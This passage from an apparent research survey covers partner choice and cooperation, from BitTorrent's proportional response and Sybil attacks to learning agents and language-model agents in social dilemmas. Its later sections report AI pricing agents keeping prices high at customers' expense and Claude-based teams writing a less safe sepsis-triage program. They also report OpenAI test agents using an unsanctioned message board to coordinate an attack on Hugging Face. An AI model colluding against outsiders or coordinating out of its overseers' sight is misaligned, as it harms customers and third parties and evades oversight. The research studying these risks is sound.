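| C receives in total | 90 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 40 |

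C does best at first because it gets half of what the faster peers upload. After three rounds it has lost most of this advantage, and in the long run each of the three receives as much as it gives.

Wu and Zhang (2007) proved that the rule converges to a *market equilibrium*, the outcome that would result if peers sold their upload capacity at fixed prices and spent all their earnings on the best offers, with supply equal to demand. In the example, a unit of upload has the same price whichever peer provides it.

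Peers get back different shares of what they upload if one has more capacity than the others can repay. If A could upload 200 kB/s, B and C would eventually give it all their upload capacity. A would receive 120 kB/s in total and send 133 to B and 67 to C. It would get back 60 per cent of what it gives on each link, the same pattern as in Baumann's equilibria with two classes of agents.

The proof requires that each good be worth the same to everyone who receives it. *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* (2019) gives an example of three players who value goods differently. The amounts they exchange alternate forever between two states, although a market equilibrium exists.

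Timing matters less in a related kind of market, where buyers have budgets of money. Kolumbus, Levy and Nisan showed that proportional response generally still converges there when buyers update at different times. This doesn't establish that it also converges in barter, because the result for file sharing "does not directly generalize" to exchange without money, according to *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024).

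Levin and colleagues implemented the rule in a program called PropShare. They found that two peers can get stuck taking turns. If A uploads to B in one round, B repays it in the next, but by then A has stopped because it received nothing from B. PropShare therefore bases its response on a weighted average of the last four rounds. It also reserves 20 per cent of its capacity for trying new partners, so it still needs something like Cohen's random choice.

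PropShare was much faster than the standard program in 20 of 21 real downloads, and about as fast as BitTyrant. In tests on about 110 computers, Levin and colleagues found that a single BitTyrant peer could not exploit a group of PropShare peers. It took 109 seconds on average, compared with 107 for a PropShare peer in the same position. An all-BitTyrant group was faster than an all-PropShare group, but only because BitTyrant peers recognise each other and use a different rule among themselves, which nobody has shown to be safe from cheating.

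A peer can still cheat in ways unrelated to how much it uploads. For instance, it can hide some of its pieces, so that its partners have less to trade with each other and stay interested in it for longer. When all peers did this, downloads took 12 per cent longer on average.

### What can a peer gain from false identities?

One user can pretend to be many, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) notes that new identities are very easy to create in decentralised systems.

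One way to exploit BitTorrent, according to Levin and colleagues, is to create many identities. BitTorrent users upload to some peers at random without requiring anything in return, and a user with a hundred identities can expect a hundred times as many of these uploads. Every user therefore has a reason to create as many identities as possible, and if they all do, everyone's downloads suffer.

In the other attack, a peer uses several identities to win several places in one peer's auction. Suppose a peer gives 20 kB/s to each of the four highest bidders, who send it 12, 9, 6 and 5 kB/s. An attacker can win one place by sending slightly more than 5 kB/s. If it uses two identities that each send slightly more than 6 kB/s, it wins two places and receives 40 kB/s in return for about 12. Sending the same 12 kB/s under one identity would get it only 20.

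Proportional response removes this second advantage. If an attacker sends a neighbour a total of $C$, divided among identities as $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, and all others together send $y$, the attacker receives

$$\sum_i W\frac{c_i}{C+y}=W\frac{C}{C+y},$$

where $W$ is the neighbour's capacity. The number of identities makes no difference.

This proof covers only one neighbour at a time. An attacker can still gain by using different identities for different neighbours, because this changes how the neighbours treat each other. In the example with capacities of 100, 80 and 40, suppose C splits into one identity that sends 24 to A and another that sends 16 to B. A now sends less to C and more to B, and B sends more to C. In the long run, C receives about 26.8 from A and 14.3 from B, for a total of 41.1 instead of 40. C could get the same result under its own name by ignoring the rule and always sending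 24 and 16. The only advantage of the false identities is that each one appears to follow the rule.

The gain here is 3 per cent, but it can be much larger in other networks. *Agent incentives of strategic behavior in resource exchange* (2019) proved that a single attacker can at most double what it receives in a network without loops. *Tight incentive analysis of Sybil attacks against the market equilibrium* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extended this limit to all networks and showed that it can't be lowered. The limit applies to trade under the proportional rule, so it doesn't cover free uploads to newcomers.

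Many BitTorrent programs can refuse multiple connections from the same internet address, which stops most ordinary users from connecting more than once but doesn't stop someone who controls many addresses. Levin and colleagues suggest making newcomers work for their first pieces. A peer would send the newcomer an encrypted piece and release the key only after the newcomer had passed the piece on to another peer.

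Another option is to make each new identity harder to create, for example by requiring the computer to solve a puzzle. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) studies this for systems in which users pay each other in an artificial currency. It finds that honest users do worse as others create false identities, which gives them more reason to create their own. It also finds that making identities modestly harder to create can be enough to make an extra one unprofitable.

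### How special is file sharing?

Some features of BitTorrent should carry over to other systems in which agents choose their partners. A peer needs only its own records of what each partner has done, so nobody has to keep a central account or know the whole network. Any such system also has to give strangers something before they have earned it, and cheats will try to collect it. If partners get a fixed reward for passing a threshold, they have a reason to contribute just enough to pass it.

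Fast and reliable measurement is harder to reproduce. A peer can measure within seconds how much a partner has sent, and can check each piece against a published fingerprint of the file. The researcher from the earlier sections may need a year to find out whether a co-author's analysis was any good. If she judged him on his last 20 seconds or even 20 days of work, she would mostly be responding to chance.

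Upload capacity can also be split into almost any amounts, and even a small amount is useful. But when benefits are S-shaped, as in the 2010 model, a small trial investment may give the partner almost nothing to respond to. For example, a researcher who spread a fifth of their time over ten new colleagues probably wouldn't produce any papers with them.

Peers in the same group also want the same file, so they can compare contributions in kilobytes. In most other exchanges, partners want different things, and one may have nothing the other needs. Most users also give up little by uploading, and a peer that loses a partner can often find another within minutes. An agent that depends on a few partners with rare skills has more to lose by cutting one off, so it has more reason to tolerate a temporary drop in what that partner contributes.

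## Do artificial agents learn to favour particular partners?

Very simple learning programs come to favour particular partners, even when all partners treat them equally well. Programs that learn from rewards can also learn to pick cooperative partners. There is less evidence of such preferences in agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. These agents often cooperate a lot but respond only weakly to what a particular partner does.

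### Networks that grow from repeated visits

In an early model by Skyrms and Pemantle (2000), in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, each agent visits one other agent every day. Agent $i$ gives each other agent $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, which starts at 1, and visits $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}.$$

After the visit, agent $i$ adds its payoff to the weight of the agent it visited:

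$$w_{ij}(t+1)=w_{ij}(t)+u_{ij}(t).$$

In the simplest version, the visitor gets a payoff of 1 whoever the host is, and the host gets nothing. With ten agents, agent A starts with an 11 per cent chance of visiting each of the other nine. If it visits B, B's weight rises to 2 out of a total of 10. The next day, A has a 20 per cent chance of returning to B and a 10 per cent chance of visiting each of the others.

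The probabilities soon settle at unequal values, which differ from one run to the next. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, an agent ended up making more than half its visits to one host. Luck also determines the final network in the model of Do and colleagues, but there small differences grow because stronger links bring better returns. In this model they don't grow on average, since A's expected probability of visiting B tomorrow equals its probability today. Early luck lasts because visits add to a growing total, so each new one changes the probabilities less.

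If the host benefits too, each agent adds 1 to the weight it gives the other, and their preferences become nearly mutual. These preferences can take a very long time to settle. With three agents, each eventually divides its visits equally between the other two, but two of them may almost ignore the third for a long time first. The probability of still being close to such a state falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of time, so it halves each time the elapsed time grows eightfold.

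Agents become far more loyal if they gradually forget past payoffs. Skyrms and Pemantle modelled this by multiplying all weights by a number below 1 before adding each day's payoff. Suppose A has visited B fifty times in a row. A would still visit someone else 14 per cent of the time without forgetting, but less than 0.5 per cent of the time with a factor of 0.9. When only visitors benefit, each forgetful agent eventually settles on one host and visits it forever. When hosts benefit as well, most agents form exclusive pairs, and some form stars. If agents also make rare random visits, the larger stars break up, leaving pairs and, if the number of agents is odd, one group of three.

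Agents can also sort themselves by behaviour. In the stag hunt, two agents who both hunt stag get 1 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a rabbit hunter gets 0.75 whatever the other does. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that, without forgetting, stag hunters eventually visit only stag hunters, because a visit to a rabbit hunter adds nothing to that partner's weight. Rabbit hunters end up with each other, even though they do equally well with anyone, because the stag hunters no longer visit them.

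When agents could also change what they hunted, the result depended on how quickly they did so. In each round, each agent had a certain probability of switching to whatever had been most successful in the last round. When that probability was 10 per cent, all the agents ended up hunting stag in 22 per cent of simulations, compared with 71 per cent when it was 1 per cent. Slower switching gives stag hunters time to find each other before they give up hunting stag.

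### Learning whom to play with

In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) is an influential early study of partner choice that used a reinforcement learning method called Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward from each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Each agent in the study chooses a partner, who can't refuse, and the two play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

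With random partners, the agents learned to defect. When they could choose, most interactions ended in mutual cooperation after about 15,000 episodes of training, on average over 14 runs. They took an indirect route there:

1. All agents learned to defect, because they didn't yet know how to choose a good partner.
2. They learned to find cooperators and exploit them. Cooperators were chosen more often, however, so they had more opportunities to earn rewards.
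3. Agents learned to defect against partners who had just defected, which made exploitation less profitable.
4. Most agents settled on cooperating with partners who had just cooperated and defecting against those who hadn't.

Anastassacos and colleagues call the final strategy tit-for-tat, but an agent sees only its partner's last action, which may have been towards someone else, so this isn't direct reciprocity. An agent that punishes a defector therefore looks like a defector itself, and others choose it less often in the next round. Midway through training, agents who always cooperated earned the most, because they benefited when others punished defectors without suffering the consequences of punishing. The agents favour whoever has a good recent record and don't build up a history with particular partners.

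Cooperation also depended on how often the agents tried actions at random. When they did this too rarely, they failed to reach a cooperative outcome even in twice as many episodes. When they did it more often, they went through the four stages faster but cooperated less at the end.

Later studies also treat partner choice as a separate learning problem. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) gives agents separate neural networks for choosing an opponent and for playing against it. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) applies Q-learning to choosing which links to keep.

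### When choosing partners makes cooperation pay

Simulations show that partner choice can help, but they don't show exactly when. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives a condition for when it helps learners who play the prisoner's dilemma with benefit $b$ and cost $c$. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it uses with every partner. After every episode, it makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. On average, this shifts its probability of cooperating in the direction that raises its own reward, as the payoff-climbing rule does. But the agent estimates that direction from a few games, so any single step may be wrong.

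In the simplest case, an episode has two rounds. The agent meets a random partner, and the pair stays together for the second round only if both cooperated in the first. Otherwise the agent gets a new random partner. Let $y$ be a partner's probability of cooperating, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $y$ in the population. We can then work out the advantage of cooperating over defecting as follows.

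1. Cooperating in the second round costs $c$ and brings nothing in return, because the episode is over.
2. Cooperating in the first round also costs $c$, but it affects whom the agent meets next. With probability $y$, the partner cooperates too and stays. With probability $1-y$, a new partner arrives, who cooperates with probability $\mu$. Averaged over all possible first partners, the second-round partner cooperates with probability
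$$E[y^2+(1-y)\mu]=\mu+E[y^2]-\mu^2=\mu+\sigma^2.$$
3. If the agent defects in the first round, it always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability $\mu$.
4. Cooperating in the first round therefore makes the next partner more likely to cooperate by $\sigma^2$, which is worth $b\sigma^2$. Subtracting the costs of both rounds leaves $b\sigma^2-2c$.

Cooperation rises on average if

$$b\sigma^2>2c.$$

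Suppose half the population cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. The mean probability of cooperating is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. An agent that cooperates first has a 66 per cent chance of meeting cooperation in the second round, compared with 50 per cent for one that defects. This difference makes cooperating first worthwhile only if $b$ is more than 12.5 times $c$.

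The variance of probabilities can't exceed 1/4, its value when half the agents always cooperate and the others never do. Russell and colleagues' condition therefore requires $b>8c$ in two-round episodes. They conclude only that such episodes always require $b>4c$, which is true but too weak. If $b=6c$, for instance, an agent gains at most $1.5c$ from cooperating but gives up $2c$. Longer episodes relax the requirement, since an agent can benefit from a good partner for more rounds.

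The opposite rule, under which a pair stays together only if both defected, works equally well in two-round episodes. An agent that cooperates then always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability $\mu$. An agent that defects tends to keep a partner who defects often, so its chance of meeting cooperation falls to $\mu-\sigma^2$, which in the example is 34 per cent instead of 50. Both rules create the same difference between cooperating and defecting, the first by giving cooperators better partners and the second by giving defectors worse ones.

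If all agents are identical, neither rule can start cooperation on average, because the variance is zero and a partner who stays is no better than a new one. But chance can create differences. Russell and colleagues started a population in which everyone cooperated half the time, and a cooperative group formed when they raised the learning rate, which determines how much an agent changes its behaviour after each episode. The larger changes meant that agents with lucky and unlucky experiences came to behave differently.

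Chance also seems to matter in their main simulations, which they averaged over 30 runs with 1,000 agents each. With $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, the condition requires a variance above 0.067. Their starting distribution has a variance of only 0.05, so cooperation should have declined on average. Yet some agents became reliable cooperators while others became reliable defectors. The formula therefore describes the average direction of learning well, but it isn't a strict requirement for cooperation in a noisy population.

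The average dynamics can't lead to full cooperation either. As agents become more alike, the variance shrinks and the advantage of cooperating disappears, because a good partner is worth keeping only when others are worse.

Agents in this model can choose whether to stay with a particular partner, but they cooperate at their usual rate even with an excellent one. This is also why a rule that always keeps pairs together leads to defection. Agents that remembered their partners could practise tit-for-tat over a long relationship, but these agents have no such memory. The model also fixes the rules for staying and leaving in advance, although agents in other work cited by the paper learned to stay only after mutual cooperation.

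A related model makes cooperation depend on how long a relationship has lasted. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), two agents start over whenever their moves differ. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and exploiting a cooperator gives 5. If pairs cooperate from the start, a defector can get 5 every round. If pairs defect for one round first, a defector alternates between 1 and 5, an average of 3, which is no worse than cooperating. With two opening rounds of defection, the defector's average falls to about 2.3, so patient agents do better by cooperating after those rounds.

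Here successful strategies spread by imitation, and populations tend to settle on strategies that defect more times at the start of a partnership than they need to. Agents therefore treat newcomers worse than established partners, even though everyone follows the same strategy.

### Language models compared with people

Researchers turn a language model into a player by describing the game in a text, the *prompt*, and carrying out the move in the model's answer. The model itself usually doesn't change during the game, so it can adapt only by using information about earlier rounds in the prompt.

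*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families to repeat the large human network experiment described earlier. Each agent saw its neighbours' last choices and payoffs, then made a single choice for all of them. The prompts called the two options green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

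Cooperation rates varied widely between models. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the detailed comparison. The table gives the average rate of cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% (17 points) | 29% (7 points) |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | 41% (16 points) | 31% (15 points) |
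| Grid, neighbours change each round | 29% (21 points) | 24% (5 points) |
| Unequal numbers, neighbours change each round | 32% (21 points) | 36% (9 points) |

In the simulated groups, as in the human ones, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on both fixed networks. But the averages differed by 4 to 9 percentage points between the simulated and human groups. The researchers had also picked the closest of nine models, so some of the resemblance may come from that choice.

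The agents matched people less well at the individual level. On three of the four networks, people differed from each other more than twice as much as the agents did. On the grid with changing neighbours, identical players cooperating at random at the human average rate would have matched the human distribution slightly better than Llama 4 did.

The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. On the fixed grid, after an agent had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again differed from that of people in the same situation by an average of 39 percentage points. After it had defected, its response to more cooperative neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the first gap to 25 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues got consistent responses in 20 repeated runs, and changing the agents' described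 personalities or the randomness of their answers made little difference, so the mismatch is unlikely to be an accident of one run. They warn that other prompts and models still need testing.

A group average can be a poor guide to how individual agents behave. Two populations with the same average may respond quite differently to a defector.

### Do they keep good partners?

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), language models had more control over their links. Eight agents played 16 rounds. In each round, an agent could pay five cents per neighbour to give every neighbour ten cents. The program then offered agents the chance to drop a randomly chosen neighbour or add a randomly chosen stranger, and showed them what that agent had just done. They could therefore choose partners one at a time but had to treat all their current partners alike.

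The experiment used four small, freely available models. When two agents of each kind played together, cooperation depended heavily on the model and sometimes on the initial network.

| Model | Small-world network | Network with hubs | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 53% | 81% |
| Phi-3 | 28% | 31% | 37% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on the random network to its random structure, but the number of neighbours could equally explain it. Agents in the random network started with 2.5 neighbours on average, compared with 6.25 in the small-world network, so cooperating in the first round cost them about 13 cents instead of 31. An experiment that gave all the networks the same number of links could distinguish between these explanations.

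The agents made little use of their freedom to drop defectors. In the small-world network, the average number of partners rose to 6.5 of a possible seven, so 26 of the 28 possible links existed. The two Phi-3 agents must have kept nearly all their partners, although they defected most of the time. People in the experiments by Fehl and colleagues and by Sohn and colleagues were much quicker to drop defectors. But the agents had only 16 rounds and couldn't choose which link to reconsider.

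Prompts also had a large effect. Cooperation averaged 65 per cent with neutral instructions, 93 per cent when the prompt asked agents to maximise society's wealth, and 89 per cent when it asked them to maximise their own. The last figure is puzzling, because defecting always earns more within a round. Perhaps the agents expected cooperation to attract and keep partners, or perhaps any mention of maximising wealth made cooperation more likely. The experiment can't distinguish the two. Fardnia and colleagues averaged over several runs but don't say how many, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

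*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a tournament in which language-model agents could end a match and move on to another opponent. The tournament had only two teams of three players, and the paper states that it didn't explore partner choice in depth.

### Do they respond to each partner?

An agent that treats partners differently must notice how they differ and then act on those differences. Several recent experiments suggest that language models often fail to act on them.

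*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game designed to study cooperation on climate change. Players contribute to a common target and risk losing what they have left if the group misses it. In one test, the researchers scripted the other players so that any contribution was a pure loss. Every model still contributed, and two kept contributing after the outcome was certain. An agent following the payoff-climbing rule would have reduced its contributions to zero.

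*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studies pairs of agents that adjust their attitudes to risk in response to each other. The agents took their partner's preferences into account. But when one made a concession, the other made no statistically detectable concession in return, whereas people do reciprocate. The more cautious agent in a pair also moved further than the bolder one, the reverse of the pattern in people.

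*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents are less willing to cooperate when they have a longer memory, even though direct reciprocity depends on remembering what a partner did. The study tested seven models in four games, with histories of 0 to 80 past rounds and three repetitions of each setting. The agents played the same opponents throughout and knew that another round was very likely, conditions that should favour reciprocity. Longer memory may reduce cooperation because it gives agents more old defections to react to. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem because it responds only to the last round.

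None of these three experiments lets an agent divide its generosity among several partners, but researchers have begun to build experiments that come closer. *SODE* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent cooperates with a generous partner minus how often it cooperates with an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to profit from the relationship. An agent that cooperates 80 per cent of the time with the generous partner and 30 per cent with the extortionate one would score 0.5, while an agent that always cooperates would score zero.

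*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a game in which a donor gives part of its resources to a named recipient, and the agents can read a public log of messages about earlier donations. Because gifts can vary in size, this design could show whether an agent gives more to some recipients than to others. But an agent could favour a recipient because of what others have written about that recipient, so the analysis would still need to separate direct reciprocity from reputation.

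### Preferences from the first meeting

Language models can favour particular partners before those partners have done anything. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents selected collaborators from candidates with different personalities but controlled capabilities. Agents with no particular personality mostly chose conscientious partners, while conscientious agents largely preferred vigilant or open ones. The choice also depended strongly on the task. The experiment was small, with about 500 calls to a language model. A preference based on a description also may not last if the partner turns out to be unhelpful.

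*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a less restricted simulation in which 50 agents have individual personas and memories but no assigned goals. The agents decide whether to contact anyone, whom to contact, and which of three simulated social platforms to use. Some of the same pairings formed again when the researchers reran the simulation, so luck seems to matter less here than in models where all agents start out alike. The personas probably give particular agents a lasting reason to get along.

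The language that two agents used at first contact also predicted whether they would later bond. Vampire bats seem to be different, since Carter and colleagues found that behaviour in the first hours didn't clearly predict whether a relationship would form. The same 2026 study cites 2025 work by Papachristou and Yuan, in which language models choosing partners tended to pick popular agents, agents similar to themselves and partners of their existing partners. These habits can produce networks that resemble human ones. But frequent contact isn't necessarily cooperation, since an agent may write often to a partner without giving up anything for it.

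### Agents on a public forum

Observations outside the laboratory come mainly from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. People set up the agents and may continue to instruct them. If agent A replies to agent B, researchers can record a link from A to B and check whether B ever replies to A.

Most of these links run in only one direction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds replies in both directions for just under 20 per cent of links, compared with 30 to 70 per cent in some human online networks. Very active agents mainly interacted with much less active ones, which looks more like broadcasting than conversation. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also finds mostly one-way links, and fewer connected groups of three than chance would predict.

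The comparison with people depends on which human network one chooses. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) points out that many human social-media networks also have limited reciprocity, because people use them more to follow information than to maintain friendships. Replying on Moltbook takes an agent little effort and may not help the recipient. An unreciprocated link there is therefore quite different from one in the 2010 model, where one agent does all the work on a joint project.

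*MoltNet* (2026) gives a possible reason for the one-sidedness. It followed 148,000 agents over a month in early 2026 and found that they responded strongly to social rewards but showed little emotional reciprocity or real dialogue. An agent has little reason to return to the same partner if attention from the whole forum rewards it more than an exchange with one member.

The Moltbook data also may not reflect the agents' own preferences. An agent may ignore replies because its owner told it only to post, and public records don't show whether a behaviour came from the owner's instructions or the agent's own choice. A better test would give agents known instructions and limited resources, randomly assign some partners to help them, and measure whether the agents later gave more to those partners than to the others.

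## What would keep collaboration between autonomous systems stable and harmless to others?

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that AI research should treat cooperation as a subject of its own. They define *cooperative AI* as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They think this mainly requires agents to understand each other, communicate, make credible commitments and build institutions such as norms and legal systems. For example, a self-driving car may need another driver to make room before it can cross several lanes. The other driver might agree only if the car can commit to not staying in the lane.

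The agents in Do and colleagues' 2010 model have none of these abilities, so results about them may not apply to agents that do. More abilities also create more ways to fail. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish failures to coordinate on a shared goal, failures to cooperate despite different goals, and *collusion*, which is cooperation between agents that should compete. They warn that a small change in a few agents or links can change how a whole network behaves. They also note that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

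### A partner gives slightly less

In the 2010 model, a well-developed collaboration survives a small withdrawal by one partner because the other works more. If contributions are complements, the other partner also works less, but the decline soon stops. Both results assume that agents respond to their own marginal benefit. But a trained agent responds in whatever way earned rewards during training, and people may not notice how it responds until a partner withdraws.

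Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, showed this with small language models that set prices for two competing firms. In this game, a firm cooperates with its rival by keeping its price high, at customers' expense, and cooperates less when it cuts its price. They trained some agents against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that often undercut them, then paired agents with copies of themselves. In the pairs they examined most closely, agents from both kinds of training charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

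Tran and Yu tested how these agents react to cheating by duplicating the running market and making one firm in the duplicate cut its price by 10 per cent for one period. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so cheating was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival matched it, and the cheating firm lost money. But only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs that kept prices high and made such a cut unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the other firm matched them, because both firms were already charging more than a monopolist would.

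Watching agents in normal operation is therefore not enough to predict how they will respond to a partner who gives less. Developers could run the same kind of test on other collaborations if they can copy the agents and their surroundings.

### An agent makes a large planned change

In the three-agent chain, an end agent can start a valuable new collaboration that couldn't arise through small steps. Such changes needn't keep the network unstable. If agents in the 2010 model take turns and only make changes that benefit them immediately, each change raises the common function $V$, so the network can never return to an earlier state.

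An agent that plans ahead may also make changes that don't raise its payoff immediately. In the two-agent example, each agent invests 0.52 and has a payoff of 2.95. Suppose one agent, the planner, cuts its investment to 0.17 and never raises it again, while its partner continues to follow the payoff-climbing rule. The partner ends up investing 0.79. According to a new calculation with the same values, the planner's payoff rises to 3.14 and the partner's falls to 2.26. The partner's extra work keeps the project going, but it also rewards the planner for doing less.

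It is unclear how often trained agents would find such plans. In Tran and Yu's experiments, an agent could have started a costly price war to stop its rival from undercutting it for ten periods, and would have earned more than by matching the cuts. No language model learned to do this unaided. In each of the nine main runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to undercutting. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into a tenth of the responses during training, the models learned to use them, but mostly in situations similar to those in training. Simple Q-learning programs found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience as the language models.

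The trained language models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about more capable agents, which could work out a plan by reasoning instead of finding it by trial and error.

### A newcomer arrives

In the 2010 model, a newcomer gets help only if an existing agent has time for it. In Leimar and Bshary's model of food sharing, an individual's neighbourhood also has to be small before helping can evolve. Newcomers may make cooperation more stable in one respect, since partner choice favours cooperation only while agents differ enough. But a newcomer may also be a past cheat returning under a false identity.

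In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of language-model agents selling in a market. Prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers and 36 per cent above it with three, but only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Adding participants can therefore make cooperation harder to sustain, though adding a third didn't. All the sellers started together, so the results don't show what happens when an agent joins a group whose members already know each other.

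The simple models also assume that newcomers have no distinguishing features. A real AI agent may arrive with a description, a known developer or a public record. Language models already choose collaborators with some described personalities more often than others, so a newcomer's chance of finding partners may depend on more than how busy the other agents are.

### An updated model replaces a partner

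A developer can replace the AI model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. In the 2010 model, this makes no difference if the new agent has the same costs and keeps the old one's investments. If the update halves the agent's costs, both partners in the two-agent example gain. The updated agent invests 0.74 and its partner 0.37. The partner benefits more, with a payoff of 3.25 compared with 3.04, because it can now leave most of the investment to the updated agent.

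This calculation treats a better model as the same kind of agent with lower costs. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that better models can behave quite differently in a team. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, with all agents in a team running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both.

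Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference. An update could therefore make a team less safe even if the new model behaves well alone. This is an inference from uniform teams, because Srinivasan and colleagues didn't replace individual members.

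When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the two kept prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as two equal models. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, so a difference in ability need not disrupt cooperation.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

A stable collaboration can be bad for everyone outside it. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who use reputation systems to find reliable partners, and firms that agree on prices. They nevertheless hypothesize that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate usually do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits those who take part, and improvements in the ability to threaten others tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both improve remain evenly matched. This is less reassuring for people who can't take part.

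Much of the experimental evidence of harm to outsiders comes from price-setting. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the rival.

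Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but were higher with the version that repeated the importance of profit than with the one that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. With the profit version, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

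High prices are less common when sellers differ. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues with the open model DeepSeek-R1, the price increase with two sellers fell from 22 per cent to 10 per cent when one considered only the short term, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its rival's prices.

How a firm uses its agent also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Conventional learning programs ended up near the competitive price in 25 of 28 pairings. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and set a new price every period. When they saw only a summary and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level. These set-ups differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference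 mattered most.

In all these markets, a seller charges one price and can't treat one rival differently from another. The experiments show that cooperation between agents can harm outsiders, but not that partner-specific cooperation makes the harm worse.

Agents have also cooperated against an outsider in the real world, not only in simulated markets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of OpenAI's test agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face.

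### Do high prices show collusion?

Researchers disagree about what to call these results. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without anyone designing them to. Keppo and colleagues also judge by outcomes, because high prices hurt customers whatever caused them. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

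Tran and Yu call high prices collusion only if rivals would punish a firm for cutting its price, making the cut unprofitable. Of the nine pricing agents they tested without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Many of the others followed rules that had little to do with their rival. For instance, most of the models tested with Tran and Yu's own instructions changed their prices relative to costs when the researchers multiplied all amounts of money by ten.

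Fish and colleagues have some evidence of punishment, since their agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did. However, Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that considered only the current period and so had no reason to punish. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' notes with warnings about price wars, and those agents then charged more. This is good evidence that the prospect of a price war can keep prices high, but it doesn't show that the rival would start one.

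Economists have had a similar dispute about Q-learning programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes research in which one firm cut its price, its rival responded with a cut, and prices then recovered. This looked like punishment, but neither firm was following a punishment strategy.

Tran and Yu's test shows more convincingly whether agents enforce high prices, though it could miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. The cause of high prices matters to customers mainly because it affects the remedy. Hiding rivals' prices might break up a cartel that depends on punishment, but it would do little about agents that misread their market.

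### Do agents need to be selective to resist exploitation?

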